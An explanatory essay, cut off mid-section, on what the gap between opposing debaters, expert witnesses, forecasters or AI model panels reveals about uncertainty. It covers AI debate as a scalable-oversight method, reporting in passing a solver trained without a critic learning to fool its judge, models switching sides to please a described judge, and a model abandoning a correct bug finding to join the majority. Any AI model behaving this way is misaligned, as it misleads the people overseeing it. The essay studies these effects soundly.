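# What the distance between opposing debaters tells a judge about uncertainty

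## What would a judge be inferring, and from what?

Courts, arbitration panels and, since 2018, some artificial intelligence researchers settle questions by having two sides argue for opposed answers before a judge who knows less than they do. The judge may be a person, a jury or an AI model. Besides the arguments, the judge sees how far apart the two sides are, which is a natural but imperfect sign of how uncertain the true answer is. If two experts value a company at $20 and $21 a share, there seems to be much less doubt about its value than if they say $10 and $30, but the distance also depends on whom each expert is working for.

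### AI debate and its older relatives

AI debate is a proposal for supervising AI systems that know more than the people checking them, a problem researchers call scalable oversight. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sets out the basic protocol. Two models receive the same question and each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and a human judge picks the model that gave the most true and useful information. Each model is trained to win, and the game is zero-sum, so one model's gain is the other's loss.

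"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two models asked where someone should go on vacation. One answers Alaska and the other Bali. The model arguing for Alaska objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the other replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to think of passports, because each model has a reason to bring up whatever the other leaves out.

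The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question. Results so far are mixed but not discouraging. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found that human judges were correct 41.3% of the time before a debate and 57.6% after it, while weaker AI judges mostly showed no comparable gain. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate to train a model at Google DeepMind. The model both solved mathematics problems and criticized the solutions, and a weaker model judged each exchange by voting eight times. If six of the eight votes went to the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. A solver trained without a critic soon learned to fool the judge, but debate largely prevented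 this.

The closest older parallel to such a debate is a trial with opposing experts. After the computer maker Dell went private, some shareholders thought the price was too low and asked a Delaware court to determine the fair value of their shares. According to CFO, a publication for finance executives, the shareholders' expert valued them at $28.61 each and the company's expert at $12.68. The trial court settled on $17.62. The gap, or distance between the two sides' claims on the same question, was $15.93. The midpoint, or average of the two claims, was about $20.65, roughly $3 above the court's figure.

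A Delaware judge in such a case may adopt one side's model, blend the two or build a new one. Arbitrators may award any amount in conventional arbitration, but in final-offer arbitration they must choose one of the two offers. AI debate is usually closer to final-offer arbitration, since the judge picks a winner.

### Who picks the sides

In a debate with assigned sides, each debater is told which position to defend, whatever it believes. A company's expert witness is in a similar position when shareholders sue, because everyone expects the expert to side with the company. Irving and colleagues wanted AI debates to have chosen sides instead. Each debater chooses what to argue for, and both may choose the same position, so neither has to lie.

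Most experiments have nonetheless used assigned sides, because testing whether liars lose requires a debater who lies. In the first experiment, two programs argued over which digit an image showed, and the researchers fixed in advance which program would be honest. In their 2026 study, Carro and colleagues also required every debater to keep to a line of argument consistent with its assigned position. They worried that models trained to be truthful would otherwise drift towards a shared view and merely word it differently. The rule may therefore have kept the debaters further apart than they would have been without it.

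The fact that two debaters disagree can inform a judge only if they could have agreed. In the "open debate" of *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), one debater defends the answer that the model itself prefers, but the other automatically gets the opposite answer, so the two still disagree every time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) removed that constraint by letting a critic agree or disagree with a proposed answer.

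The side a debater chooses may reflect a forecast of the verdict more than a belief about the answer. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) first recorded four models' views on moral and other subjective questions. They then described a judge who leaned the other way and asked each model to choose a side to defend. The models often switched to the judge's side, but they rarely switched without a description of the judge.

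### Three distances and three uncertainties

"How far apart they stand" can mean at least three things. It can mean the distance between two numbers, such as the $15.93 between the Dell experts. It can mean the gap between yes and no answers, which, if yes counts as 1 and no as 0, is 1 whenever the debaters disagree and 0 whenever they agree. It can also refer to how likely each debater says they are to win. Only one can win, so honest and accurate chances must add up to 100%. If both say 80%, the total is 160% and at least one of them is overconfident, even if their positions are close.

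Answer uncertainty is how unsure a well-informed reader of all the evidence would be about the true answer. The judge wants to know this. The debaters' own uncertainty about the answer can be smaller or larger, since a debater may have missed half the evidence or may share a confident error with its opponent. Judge uncertainty here means how unsure the debaters are about what the judge will decide. A debater that wants to win has to care about the true answer only as far as it affects the judge's decision.

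Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, built a small mathematical model in which debaters who know the right answer can both give the same wrong one. Two debaters know everything about the world. Each names a number between 0 and 1, and then they take turns revealing facts to a judge who updates correctly on each one. A debater's score is its opponent's distance from the judge's final estimate minus its own. Suppose the facts are fair coin flips and the question is whether the number of heads is odd (1 for yes, 0 for no). As long as a single flip stays hidden, the judge's estimate stays at exactly one half. If neither debater has enough turns to reveal every flip alone, the only optimal answer for both is one half. Both then state an answer they know is off by half the scale, and the gap between them is zero because both can predict the judge's estimate.

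The opposite mismatch occurred in an experiment with human debaters. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had skilled debaters argue over questions about short stories that the judge had not read. One debater was assigned the right answer and the other a wrong one. The researchers had chosen questions that every earlier reader with unlimited time had answered correctly. Someone who had read the story would have had very little doubt about the answer, yet the two sides were fully opposed in every debate.

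### What the gap is made of

It helps to write each numerical claim as an honest estimate plus a push towards the speaker's side. Let the side that wants a high figure honestly believe *h* and add a push *a*, and let the side that wants a low figure honestly believe *l* and subtract a push *b*. Then:

- high claim = *h* + *a*
- low claim = *l* − *b*
- gap = (*a* + *b*) + (*h* − *l*)
- midpoint = (*h* + *l*)/2 + (*a* − *b*)/2

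Both debaters' exaggerations add to the gap between their answers, but they cancel in the midpoint when the two exaggerate equally. This is a problem for a judge who uses the gap to estimate uncertainty, because exaggeration that would do little harm to an estimate of the answer directly distorts the estimate of its uncertainty.

The same gap can also come from infinitely many combinations of honest disagreement and exaggeration. In a hypothetical version of the Dell case, both experts privately believed $17.62 was right but exaggerated in opposite directions, by $10.99 and $4.94. In another, one believed $25 and the other $15, and they exaggerated by $3.61 and $2.32. Both versions produce the $15.93 gap, but honest disagreement accounts for none of it in the first and almost two thirds in the second.

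How debaters are assigned to sides affects *h* − *l*, the difference between their honest estimates. If a coin flip decides who argues for the high figure, *h* − *l* is as likely to be negative as positive and averages zero over many cases, so the average gap comes entirely from exaggeration. Harder questions might scatter the honest estimates more widely, which would make gaps more variable but no wider on average. If both debaters are copies of one model with the same information, as in the 2026 experiments of Carro and colleagues, *h* and *l* should also be close to equal in each case, as well as on average. Litigants, however, choose their experts, and a shareholder will presumably prefer one whose honest estimate is already high. That selection makes *h* − *l* positive before anyone exaggerates.

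### How much a wide gap should move a judge

A signal can be accurate and still nearly useless. Forecasters have a standard way of separating the two properties, which carries over directly.

A forecast is calibrated if its stated chances match how often things turn out that way: of all the days with a 30% chance of rain, it rains on about 30%. Resolution is how far the forecasts separate cases that turn out differently. A forecaster in a town where it rains on 30% of days can say "30%" every morning and be perfectly calibrated with no resolution whatever. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated chance and the outcome (1 or 0), splits accordingly:

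Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + miscalibration

A lower score is better. The first term is the variance of the outcome, which no forecast can change. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) describes resolution as the part of that uncertainty which the forecasts explain. Resolution doesn't depend on whether the forecasts point in the right direction. In an extreme case from *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026), a forecast that is always exactly backwards has the highest possible resolution and very poor calibration. A gap between debaters could also have high resolution and poor calibration. If narrow gaps reliably went with hard questions, as in the coin-flip example, a judge who knew this could make good use of them.

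Now apply this to the gap. Suppose that 30% of the questions before a judge are hard, in the sense that answer uncertainty is high. Suppose that a wide gap appears in 90% of the hard questions and in 80% of the easy ones, because debaters exaggerate in both. Out of 1,000 questions, 300 are hard and 270 of these show a wide gap. Another 700 are easy and 560 of these show a wide gap. Bayes' rule, which gives the chance of a cause once its effect has appeared, amounts here to counting:

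chance of "hard" given a wide gap = 270 / (270 + 560) = 32.5%

The judge started at 30% and has moved by two and a half points. The change is small because it depends on the ratio of the 90% to the 80%, and those figures are close. If only 20% of easy questions had shown a wide gap, the same observation would have moved the judge from 30% to about 66%.

A narrow gap is more informative than a wide one in this example, because it is rarer and is twice as common among easy questions as among hard ones. It lowers the chance that a question is hard to 17.6%. A judge who said 32.5% after every wide gap and 17.6% after every narrow one would be fully calibrated but would explain only about 1.5% of the variance in which questions are hard.

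With assigned yes/no sides, the gap no longer gives the judge even this evidence. It is 1 for every question, hard or easy, so the ratio is one and the chance of "hard" stays at 30%. The debates run by Michael and colleagues show that debate can still help the judge. Before the arguments began, their judges nearly always gave the two answers close to even chances, and by the end they were right 84% of the time. The gap was the same in every debate, so it can't have caused that improvement. The judges learned from the arguments and the passages the debaters quoted.

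### Two readings of a wide gap

People who see opposing experts far apart tend to draw one of two conclusions.

One inference a judge could draw from a wide gap is that the question is open. Company valuation supports this reading. Experts in valuation cases often use a discounted cash flow model, which adds up the cash a company will earn in future and counts later money for less. *Data Pinpoints Expert Valuation Differences* (2019), from the consultancy Analysis Group, notes that modest changes to the inputs can produce a wide range of values, and that some inputs depend on subjective questions with no definitive answer. In the simplest version of the model, value equals next year's cash divided by the difference between the discount rate and the growth rate. With a discount rate of 9%, raising expected growth from 3% to 5% raises the value by half. Two honest experts could easily differ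 by two points on growth, and on this view a judge who sees them far apart has learned that the answer depends on something nobody can know precisely.

The other conclusion is that the experts disagreed because they were paid to. The Dell court observed that two distinguished scholars had applied similar principles and ended up 126% apart, and called this "a recurring problem." In a later case, *Verition Partners Master Fund Ltd v Aruba Networks Inc*, the Delaware court gave no weight to the experts' divergent valuations. It noted that earlier decisions had cautioned against relying on cash flow analyses by adversarial experts where reliable market evidence exists, and instead used the share price, which had averaged $17.13 over thirty days. If two experts' valuations would have been far apart whatever the company was worth, the gap between them is not evidence of anything about the company.

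In the decomposition, the first reading attributes most of the gap to *h* − *l* and the second to *a* + *b*. The two readings are partly compatible, because when a model is sensitive to its inputs, an expert can also push its output further without saying anything indefensible.

Pushes alone don't establish the second reading either. If every expert always pushed by exactly $5, a judge who knew this could subtract $10 from each gap to get the honest difference. Even large pushes undermine this inference only if they vary for reasons the judge cannot see, such as a bolder expert or a richer client. Rules can also change the pushes, for instance by rewarding a debater that admits ignorance and can justify it, as Irving and colleagues suggested. And if exaggerating gets easier as the evidence gets thinner, pushes will grow with answer uncertainty, so the gap between two dishonest claims could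 still tell the judge something about that uncertainty.

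## How well does disagreement predict error when nobody is rewarded for disagreeing?

If neither side exaggerates, the pushes *a* and *b* are zero, and the gap is the difference between two honest estimates. Economists have long studied a similar case, because central banks regularly survey panels of forecasters without assigning them sides. Researchers have recently run similar tests on panels of AI models. Disagreement has predicted error better among the models than among the forecasters. In both cases, agreement is weak evidence that an answer is right, because members of a group can share a mistake.

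### The errors that forecasters share

Lahiri and Sheng (2010), in *Measuring forecast uncertainty by disagreement*, split each forecaster's error into two parts. One part is a shock that hits every forecast alike, such as an energy crisis that nobody predicted. The other part is the forecaster's own, such as a misjudged trend. Write *s* for the shared error and *e* for a forecaster's own error. For two forecasters:

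- first forecaster's error = *s* + *e*₁
- second forecaster's error = *s* + *e*₂
- gap between their forecasts = the difference between *e*₁ and *e*₂

The shared error drops out of the gap. If the forecasters' own errors are independent of each other and of the shared one, the variances add up:

uncertainty = disagreement + variance of the shared error

Uncertainty here means the variance of a typical forecaster's error, and disagreement means the variance of the forecasts around their average. Shared shocks add to every forecaster's error without moving the forecasts apart, so disagreement understates uncertainty whenever such shocks are possible, and most when they are large.

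Suppose each forecast of next year's inflation has an individual error with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points and an error shared by all forecasters with a standard deviation of 0.4. The variances, 0.09 and 0.16, add up to an uncertainty of 0.25, so a typical forecast misses by about half a point. If an energy crisis raises the shared error's standard deviation to 1.2, the typical miss grows to about 1.2 points, but the forecasters disagree no more than before.

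When two honest experts make the same error, the midpoint of their estimates moves by the full amount of the error, but the gap between them doesn't change. A judge who splits the difference therefore has no protection against the error and can't detect it from the gap. Equal exaggeration by opposing debaters has the reverse effect, since it widens the gap but cancels in the midpoint.

Lahiri and Sheng concluded that disagreement reliably indicates uncertainty only under some conditions. Its reliability depends on how stable the economy is and how far ahead the forecasts look, since a longer horizon leaves more time for shocks that affect all forecasters. They found support for this in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, whose members give probabilities for ranges of outcomes as well as single estimates.

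Disagreement can even shrink while uncertainty grows. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) describes a "stale-consensus effect" among forecasters who all rely on old information. If two people guess today's temperature, one from yesterday's reading and the other from the reading the day before that, their guesses may differ by several degrees in an unsettled week. If the readings are instead 30 and 31 days old, both people will guess the seasonal average and agree almost perfectly, although each knows less about today's temperature.

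### What the surveys found

Rich and Tracy (2018), in *A Closer Look at the Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement*, studied the European Central Bank's quarterly survey from 1999 to 2017. About 40 forecasters predict growth, inflation and unemployment a year ahead, and each assigns probabilities to ranges of outcomes, which shows how uncertain they say they are. Rich and Tracy compared the width of each forecaster's distribution with the distance between that forecaster's estimate and everyone else's.

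After Rich and Tracy allowed for differences between forecasters and between quarters, a forecaster's distance from the others explained essentially none of the variation in stated uncertainty. A second measure, which compared whole probability distributions, explained somewhat more, but still little. The results were similar in the calm years before 2008 and the more turbulent years after 2009.

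Part of the reason is that stated uncertainty was largely a personal habit, with some forecasters consistently giving wide ranges and others narrow ones, while disagreement rose and fell across the whole panel and jumped sharply during the financial crisis. *Tolerable Inflation, Intolerable Uncertainty* (2026) reports another mismatch in survey data. When inflation ran below the central bank's target, forecasters disagreed more about where it was heading, but each stayed as confident as before.

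The evidence from other surveys is slightly more encouraging. Rich and Tracy describe the results from the American survey as mixed, with some studies finding a positive link and others a very weak one. They also cite work on the Bank of England's survey that found a strong correlation once the data included the start of the financial crisis. The researchers concluded that large swings in disagreement are informative, but small ones mostly aren't.

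These studies mostly compare disagreement with the uncertainty that forecasters report, which can be badly wrong. Comparing disagreement with actual errors is a more direct test. *When AI Advisors Agree* (Ramdowar, 2026) did this for AI forecasts on iPulse AI, the investment research platform where Ramdowar works. Google's Gemini models, prompted to follow seven different investment approaches, had predicted the quarterly returns of 232 shares, currencies and other assets in four batches.

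The seven approaches made larger errors when they disagreed more, but their disagreement picked out assets whose prices move a lot, rather than cases where the forecasters were unusually skilful or clumsy. In the quarter of cases where they agreed most, their average forecast missed the actual return by 10.31 percentage points. Where they agreed least, it missed by 21.05. Ramdowar also scored a rule that always predicts no change in price, and its error rose almost identically, from 9.89 to 21.15 points.

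Among assets of similar volatility, Ramdowar found no clear relationship between disagreement and error, so disagreement tells an investor little about when to trust the panel. It does tell a judge something about how uncertain the answer is, since the volatile assets were harder for anyone to predict. But price history gave the same information at least as well. The average error was 7.97 points in the quarter of cases with the calmest recent prices, although this advantage over disagreement disappeared when Ramdowar left out one of the four batches. Most questions that reach a judge have no price history, so the judge may have to rely on disagreement, the cruder signal.

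### Models that are wrong together

If AI models made mistakes independently of each other, unanimous agreement among a panel of them would be strong evidence that their answer was right. Nine such models, each right two thirds of the time, would almost never all pick the same wrong answer.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven model families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Each pair already had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted the most common label as correct. The models' majority answer was wrong 36.9% of the time when any model dissented and 9.1% of the time when all nine agreed. Disagreement therefore predicted error, but if the models had been independent, the error rate when all nine agreed would have been about 0.02%. All nine models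 were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected under independence.

This experiment also comes unusually close to measuring answer uncertainty. The sentences are all the evidence, so if 100 readers split over a pair, its meaning is open to doubt. The spread of the models' votes tracked the spread of the human labels only loosely, with a rank correlation of 0.30, where 1 would mean that both put the pairs in the same order.

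A standard formula converts the correlation between errors into a number of independent votes. For *k* models whose errors have an average correlation of *ρ*:

effective number of votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

Kohli's nine models had a correlation (*ρ*) of 0.391, which gives 2.18 effective votes. Adding more models of the same sort could not raise the number of effective votes above 1/*ρ*, or about 2.6. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456, which is slightly worse.

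*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of hundreds of models, found that accurate models were more likely than weak ones to make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found the same pattern in newer models choosing the better of two responses. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies and were each right about 92% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their three votes were worth about 1.4 independent ones. The correlation among leading models barely changed when Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how hard weaker models had found each pair of responses, so the difficulty of the pairs doesn't seem to explain it.

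A small calculation shows what such a correlation does to a judge's inferences. Take two models that each choose the wrong response 8% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.56:

chance that both are wrong = 0.08² + 0.56 × 0.08 × 0.92 ≈ 4.8%

The models disagree on about 6.5% of the pairs. When they do, one of them must be wrong, and without further evidence the judge can do no better than a coin flip. When they agree, the chance that both are wrong is still about 5%, compared with 8% for one model alone. If their errors were independent, that chance would be below 1%. The judge therefore learns much more from disagreement than from agreement. The reverse was true in the earlier example of exaggerating debaters, where a narrow gap was more informative.

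In Lahiri and Sheng's terms, if the correlation *ρ* comes from a single shared error, it equals that error's share of the total variance. At 0.56, disagreement would reflect only 44% of the uncertainty, and adding more similar models would not reveal the rest.

Mixing strong and weak models makes a panel's votes more independent. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open ones, and adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number of votes from 1.88 to 3.83. But the mixed panel's majority was right on 91.5% of the pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies. The panel that answers most accurately may therefore not be the best one for finding out how doubtful an answer is.

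Shared errors can also lead a majority vote to reject a correct answer that someone on the panel gave. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Counting votes can't separate well-founded dissent from mistaken dissent, and a judge who could would have done much better than the vote.

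### What the dissenters have to say

In a 3-to-2 vote, the minority may have found decisive evidence or misread the question. Jiang (2026) tried to distinguish these cases in *DISCOUQ*. Five copies of the model Qwen3.5-27B, each prompted to reason in a different style, independently answered 2,750 yes/no and multiple-choice questions. Whenever they disagreed, the same model read all five lines of reasoning and assessed how much evidence the two sides shared, whether the minority raised anything new, how sound the minority's argument was, how confident the majority sounded, and how late in the reasoning the two sides diverged. A simple statistical model, fitted to questions with known answers, used these assessments and the vote count to estimate the probability that the majority was right.

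Jiang scored each method by the chance that it gives a randomly chosen right answer higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Counting votes scored 0.770 on average, and adding the structure of the disagreement raised this to 0.802. A model that read all five responses, then gave its own answer and confidence, scored 0.791.

Calibration improved more, with the average difference between stated confidence and actual accuracy falling from 8.4 percentage points with vote counting to 3.6. But the comparison is partly unfair to vote counting, because Jiang treated three votes out of five as a 60% probability, and such majorities may not be right 60% of the time. Fitting the vote count to known answers would probably have removed much of the error. The gain from 0.770 to 0.802 is better evidence that the reasons contain information the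 votes don't.

That gain was uneven. On the close votes in MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, the score rose from 0.749 to 0.814. But across close votes on all four tests, the model that read the full responses scored higher than Jiang's method, 0.736 to 0.711. Plain vote counting also beat the method, 0.796 to 0.766, on a set of science questions where the models were right 96% of the time, which left the method few errors to learn from.

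Jiang's most encouraging result for a judge came from mixing models. On a test of common misconceptions, he replaced two of the five Qwen copies with a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B. The panel disagreed on fewer questions, 49.2% instead of 54.3%, but the vote count predicted error much better, with its score rising from 0.798 to 0.881. This fits what Hossain and colleagues found about mixed panels. Copies of one model disagree partly because of chance variation in sampling, whereas disagreements between different models are more likely to reflect differences in what they know.

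### What happens when the models look again

The models in these panels all answered independently. Designers of multi-agent systems often have the models read one another's answers and revise their own instead, usually hoping that discussion will correct mistakes. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, measured how such discussion affects disagreement.

Seven models from seven providers judged whether 600 solutions to programming problems were correct. Shu could check every verdict by running the code against a full set of tests. In the blind vote, the models split 4 to 3 on 98 solutions. The majority was right on 65.3% of these and 85.5% of the rest. The majority was therefore nearly twice as likely to be wrong on a close split as it was overall (34.7% compared with 17.8%). Close splits accounted for about 32% of the wrong verdicts and 13% of the right ones. The ratio of these shares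 is about 2.4, far better than the 1.1 in the earlier example, and one can compute a signal's resolution from this kind of figure.

Shu then showed each model the other six verdicts, with up to 400 characters of reasoning for each, and asked it to decide again. On a fixed set of 291 solutions, the share with unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one round and 99.3% after three. The majority's accuracy barely changed, rising from 91.8% to 92.4%. The majority made 24 errors before the discussion, 8 of them unanimous, and 22 after the final round, all of them unanimous.

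Shu says that dissent had flagged two thirds of the panel's errors before the discussion erased it. This makes the loss sound larger than it was, because about 60% of all 291 solutions had some dissent. The majority was wrong on roughly 9% of the split votes and 7% of the unanimous ones, a small difference. In the full set, close splits were the ones that clearly predicted errors, and only ten of those remained among the 291.

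The rest had dropped out because Shu discarded a solution as soon as any model's reply lacked a readable verdict. These losses were not random. Of the 277 solutions lost in the first round, 31.1% had split the blind vote 4 to 3, compared with 3.7% of those that stayed. The blind majority had been right on 70.8% of the lost solutions and 92.0% of the others. One model was involved in 256 of the 277 losses, and leaving it out of the panel produced much the same jump in unanimity. Still, the results apply mostly to fairly easy cases. It remains unclear how quickly models would converge on hard cases, where their disagreement is most useful.

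Shu also asked what made the models converge, by changing what they saw before deciding again. These are the results on the 280 solutions with readable verdicts in every condition:

| What each model saw | Unanimous votes |
|---|---|
| Blind vote, before any second decision | 43.2% |
| Made-up verdicts, drawn at random | 78.2% |
| Nothing about the other models | 83.6% |
| The others' real verdicts, without reasons | 89.6% |
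| The others' real verdicts, with reasons | 93.9% |

Asking the models to take a second careful look, without mentioning anyone else, produced about 80% of the full rise in unanimity. Also showing each model the others' real verdicts brought this to 91.5%. Adding the others' reasons made only a small further difference, some of which may have come from the longer text rather than from persuasion.

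Pressure from the other models isn't the whole explanation either. The models changed between 10% and 12% of their verdicts in every condition, so seeing other answers had little effect on how often they changed them, but it did affect the direction. When Shu showed them random verdicts, 89.5% of the changes went towards the random majority. With real verdicts, 96.3% went towards the real majority. In one case, a model that had correctly found a bug withdrew its objection because most of the reviewers had approved the code. It's less clear why a second look alone makes separate models agree more. It may push them all towards the same default answer.

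An individual model that gave way to the blind majority would usually have gone from wrong to right, because that majority was right on about 91% of the split votes among the 291 solutions. The panel as a whole gained almost nothing, since the majority had already won those votes, and the final tally no longer showed which verdicts had been in dispute. The same happened in a smaller test on mathematics problems, where unanimity rose from 73.8% to 97.2% in one round and the number of unanimous errors rose from one to seven.

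In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) give a mathematical reason to distrust discussions that aim at consensus. They treat such a discussion as a filter that removes disagreements before the judge sees them. A judge who uses evidence perfectly can never do better with less of it, and does worse if a missing disagreement would have changed the decision. Real judges can misuse evidence, so a filter might occasionally help them. But when Chen and colleagues had pairs of models look for errors in other models' work, pairs that sought consensus did no better than the stronger model alone when the two differed widely in ability. The stronger model tended to abandon correct judgments to agree with the weaker one. Perfect use of both models' initial opinions would have removed 18% to 77% of the stronger model's errors.

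Shu advises collecting the blind vote and applying any outside check before the models look again. One such check ran each solution against a fifth of its tests and used the result in place of one model's vote. Replacing one vote out of seven can change the outcome only when the split is 4 to 3. On the 291 solutions, the check corrected only two blind verdicts and spoiled none, and after one round of discussion it could no longer change any. Debaters held to opposite sides can't drift into agreement like this, but they would disagree on every question, so a judge would need their independent answers from before the debate to get the warning that a split blind vote gives.

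## When does theory say that the gap measures uncertainty?

Even a gap made up entirely of exaggeration could measure uncertainty, if debaters exaggerate more when they are less certain. Economists have shown that this can happen in final-offer arbitration, where the arbitrator must choose one of the two offers as it stands, so a side that exaggerates risks having the other offer chosen. But the gap there mostly reflects how unsure the two sides are about the arbitrator, which can differ greatly from how uncertain the right answer is.

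### The price of a bolder offer

In conventional arbitration, two sides who expect the arbitrator to compromise tend to take extreme positions, as Powers (2015) explains in *An Analysis of Dual-Issue Final-Offer Arbitration*. Stevens proposed final-offer arbitration in 1966, thinking that the risk of losing outright would bring the offers closer together. Major League Baseball later adopted the method for salary disputes, and various US states have used it for police officers and firefighters, who can't legally strike there.

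Farber (1980), in *An Analysis of Final-Offer Arbitration*, and Brams and Merrill (1983), in *Equilibrium Strategies for Final-Offer Arbitration*, independently worked out which offers the two sides should make. For example, a union and an employer might disagree over a wage rise. The arbitrator has an ideal award in mind and chooses whichever offer is closer to it. Neither side knows the ideal award, but they agree on how likely each possible value is. In the simplest version, the union wants to maximize the average award and the employer wants to minimize it.

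Write *m* for the midpoint of the two offers and *F*(*m*) for the chance that the ideal award lies below it, in which case the arbitrator chooses the employer's offer. Then:

average award = employer's offer × *F*(*m*) + union's offer × (1 − *F*(*m*))

Suppose the union raises its offer slightly. If it wins anyway, which has a chance of 1 − *F*(*m*), it gains the full increase. But the midpoint also moves up by half the increase, so the union becomes a little more likely to lose. The added chance is half the increase multiplied by *f*(*m*), the probability density of the ideal award at the midpoint, and each extra loss costs the union the whole gap. At the union's best offer, the gain and the cost balance. The employer faces the same trade-off in reverse, which gives two conditions:

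- for the union: 1 − *F*(*m*) = gap × *f*(*m*) / 2
- for the employer: *F*(*m*) = gap × *f*(*m*) / 2

The right-hand sides are identical, so *F*(*m*) and 1 − *F*(*m*) must both be one half. This puts the midpoint at the median of what the two sides expect the arbitrator to want. Substituting one half into either condition gives the gap:

gap = 1 / *f*(*m*)

When the two sides have a good idea of what the arbitrator wants, the density at the median is high, so the gap is narrow. If their expectations follow a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*, the gap is *σ*√(2π), or about 2.51*σ*.

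Bazerman and Farber (1987), in *Divergent Expectations as a Cause of Disagreement in Bargaining*, supply realistic numbers. They assumed that the two sides expect an ideal award of 10% on average, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The union should then ask for 12.51% and the employer should offer 7.49%, which leaves a gap of about 5 points. This is what would happen if the employer kept to its offer and the union tried others:

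| Union's offer | Chance of winning | Average award |
|---|---|---|
| 10.00% | 73% | 9.33% |
| 11.51% | 60% | 9.90% |
| 12.51% | 50% | 10.00% |
| 13.51% | 40% | 9.91% |
| 15.51% | 23% | 9.31% |

A union that asked for the 10% it expected the arbitrator to favour would win almost three times in four, but it would lose two thirds of a point on average. Offers close to the best one do almost as well, which suggests that real offers could stray by a point or so without anyone losing much.

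The two sides in this model have the same honest forecast, so the gap is entirely exaggeration. Each side pushes its offer about 1.25*σ* away from that forecast. An observer who knew the parties were playing this game could recover their uncertainty by dividing the gap by 2.51. The midpoint would give their forecast, because the two exaggerations cancel.

Crawford showed in 1979 that if the parties knew the ideal award for certain, they would both offer it. But Brams and Merrill found that, for most common distributions, uncertain parties should make offers at least two standard deviations apart. They concluded that final-offer arbitration might not bring the two sides together as Stevens and its other supporters intended.

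The gap depends on the density at the median, so it can miss uncertainty about extreme outcomes. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the wage case goes to a much less predictable arbitrator, whose ideal award has the same average but a standard deviation of 10 points. The overall standard deviation rises from 2 to about 3.7 points, but the gap between the best offers grows only from 5.0 to 5.4 points. Dividing the new gap by 2.51 gives a standard deviation of 2.2 points, which misses most of the increase.

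### Whose uncertainty is it?

In these formulas, *σ* measures judge uncertainty, and the right wage isn't part of the calculation. Bazerman and Farber based their figure of 2 points on professional arbitrators' decisions in 25 hypothetical wage cases, after allowing for the facts of each case. Differences between arbitrators could therefore keep offers 5 points apart even if the facts left little doubt about the fair wage.

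The gap can also be small when uncertainty is large. Suppose the fair rise could be anything from 2% to 18%, but the arbitrator always favours last year's rate of inflation. Both sides will offer that rate, so the gap will be zero, as it was in Kovařík and Carey's coin-flip debate.

An arbitrator who sees a gap of 5 points therefore learns how predictable the two sides find arbitrators, which isn't obviously useful for setting a wage. It would be useful if arbitrators were least predictable when the right wage was most uncertain. That seems plausible, since arbitrators can disagree more when there is little evidence, but it depends on how they form their opinions.

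### An arbitrator who learns from the offers

*Learning in Equilibrium Models of Arbitration* (Gibbons, 1988) models an arbitrator who is trying to find the fair wage, which nobody knows exactly. Everyone knows the public facts, such as inflation and wages in similar industries. The union and the employer also share knowledge from their long experience of the workplace, and the arbitrator gathers further information through a private investigation.

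Each source has normally distributed error, and its precision is one divided by the variance of that error. The precision is *h*₀ for the public facts, *h*ₚ for the parties' information and *h*ₐ for the arbitrator's investigation. The precisions of independent sources add up when the sources are combined, so someone who read all the evidence would have a precision of *h*₀ + *h*ₚ + *h*ₐ. The answer uncertainty, expressed as a variance, is one divided by this sum.

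Gibbons first showed that the arbitrator can't ignore the offers. If the arbitrator did, the parties would centre their offers on their forecast of the arbitrator's opinion, as in Farber's model. That forecast depends on what the parties know about the fair wage, so the arbitrator could infer that knowledge from the midpoint of the offers. An arbitrator who wanted the right answer would then have good reason to use what the parties know.

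In the equilibrium that Gibbons describes, the parties centre their offers on their own best estimate of the fair wage. The arbitrator reads that estimate from the midpoint and combines it with the private investigation:

ideal award = *α* × midpoint + (1 − *α*) × arbitrator's own finding

The weight *α* is (*h*₀ + *h*ₚ) / (*h*₀ + *h*ₚ + *h*ₐ), so the arbitrator relies more on the midpoint when the parties are better informed. This reliance gives each side a reason to mislead the arbitrator. If the union asks for one point more, the midpoint rises by half a point, which raises the arbitrator's ideal award by *α* times half a point. Because the ideal award rises less than the midpoint, the arbitrator becomes less likely to choose the union's offer. In equilibrium, this lower chance of winning is just enough to deter the union from asking for more.

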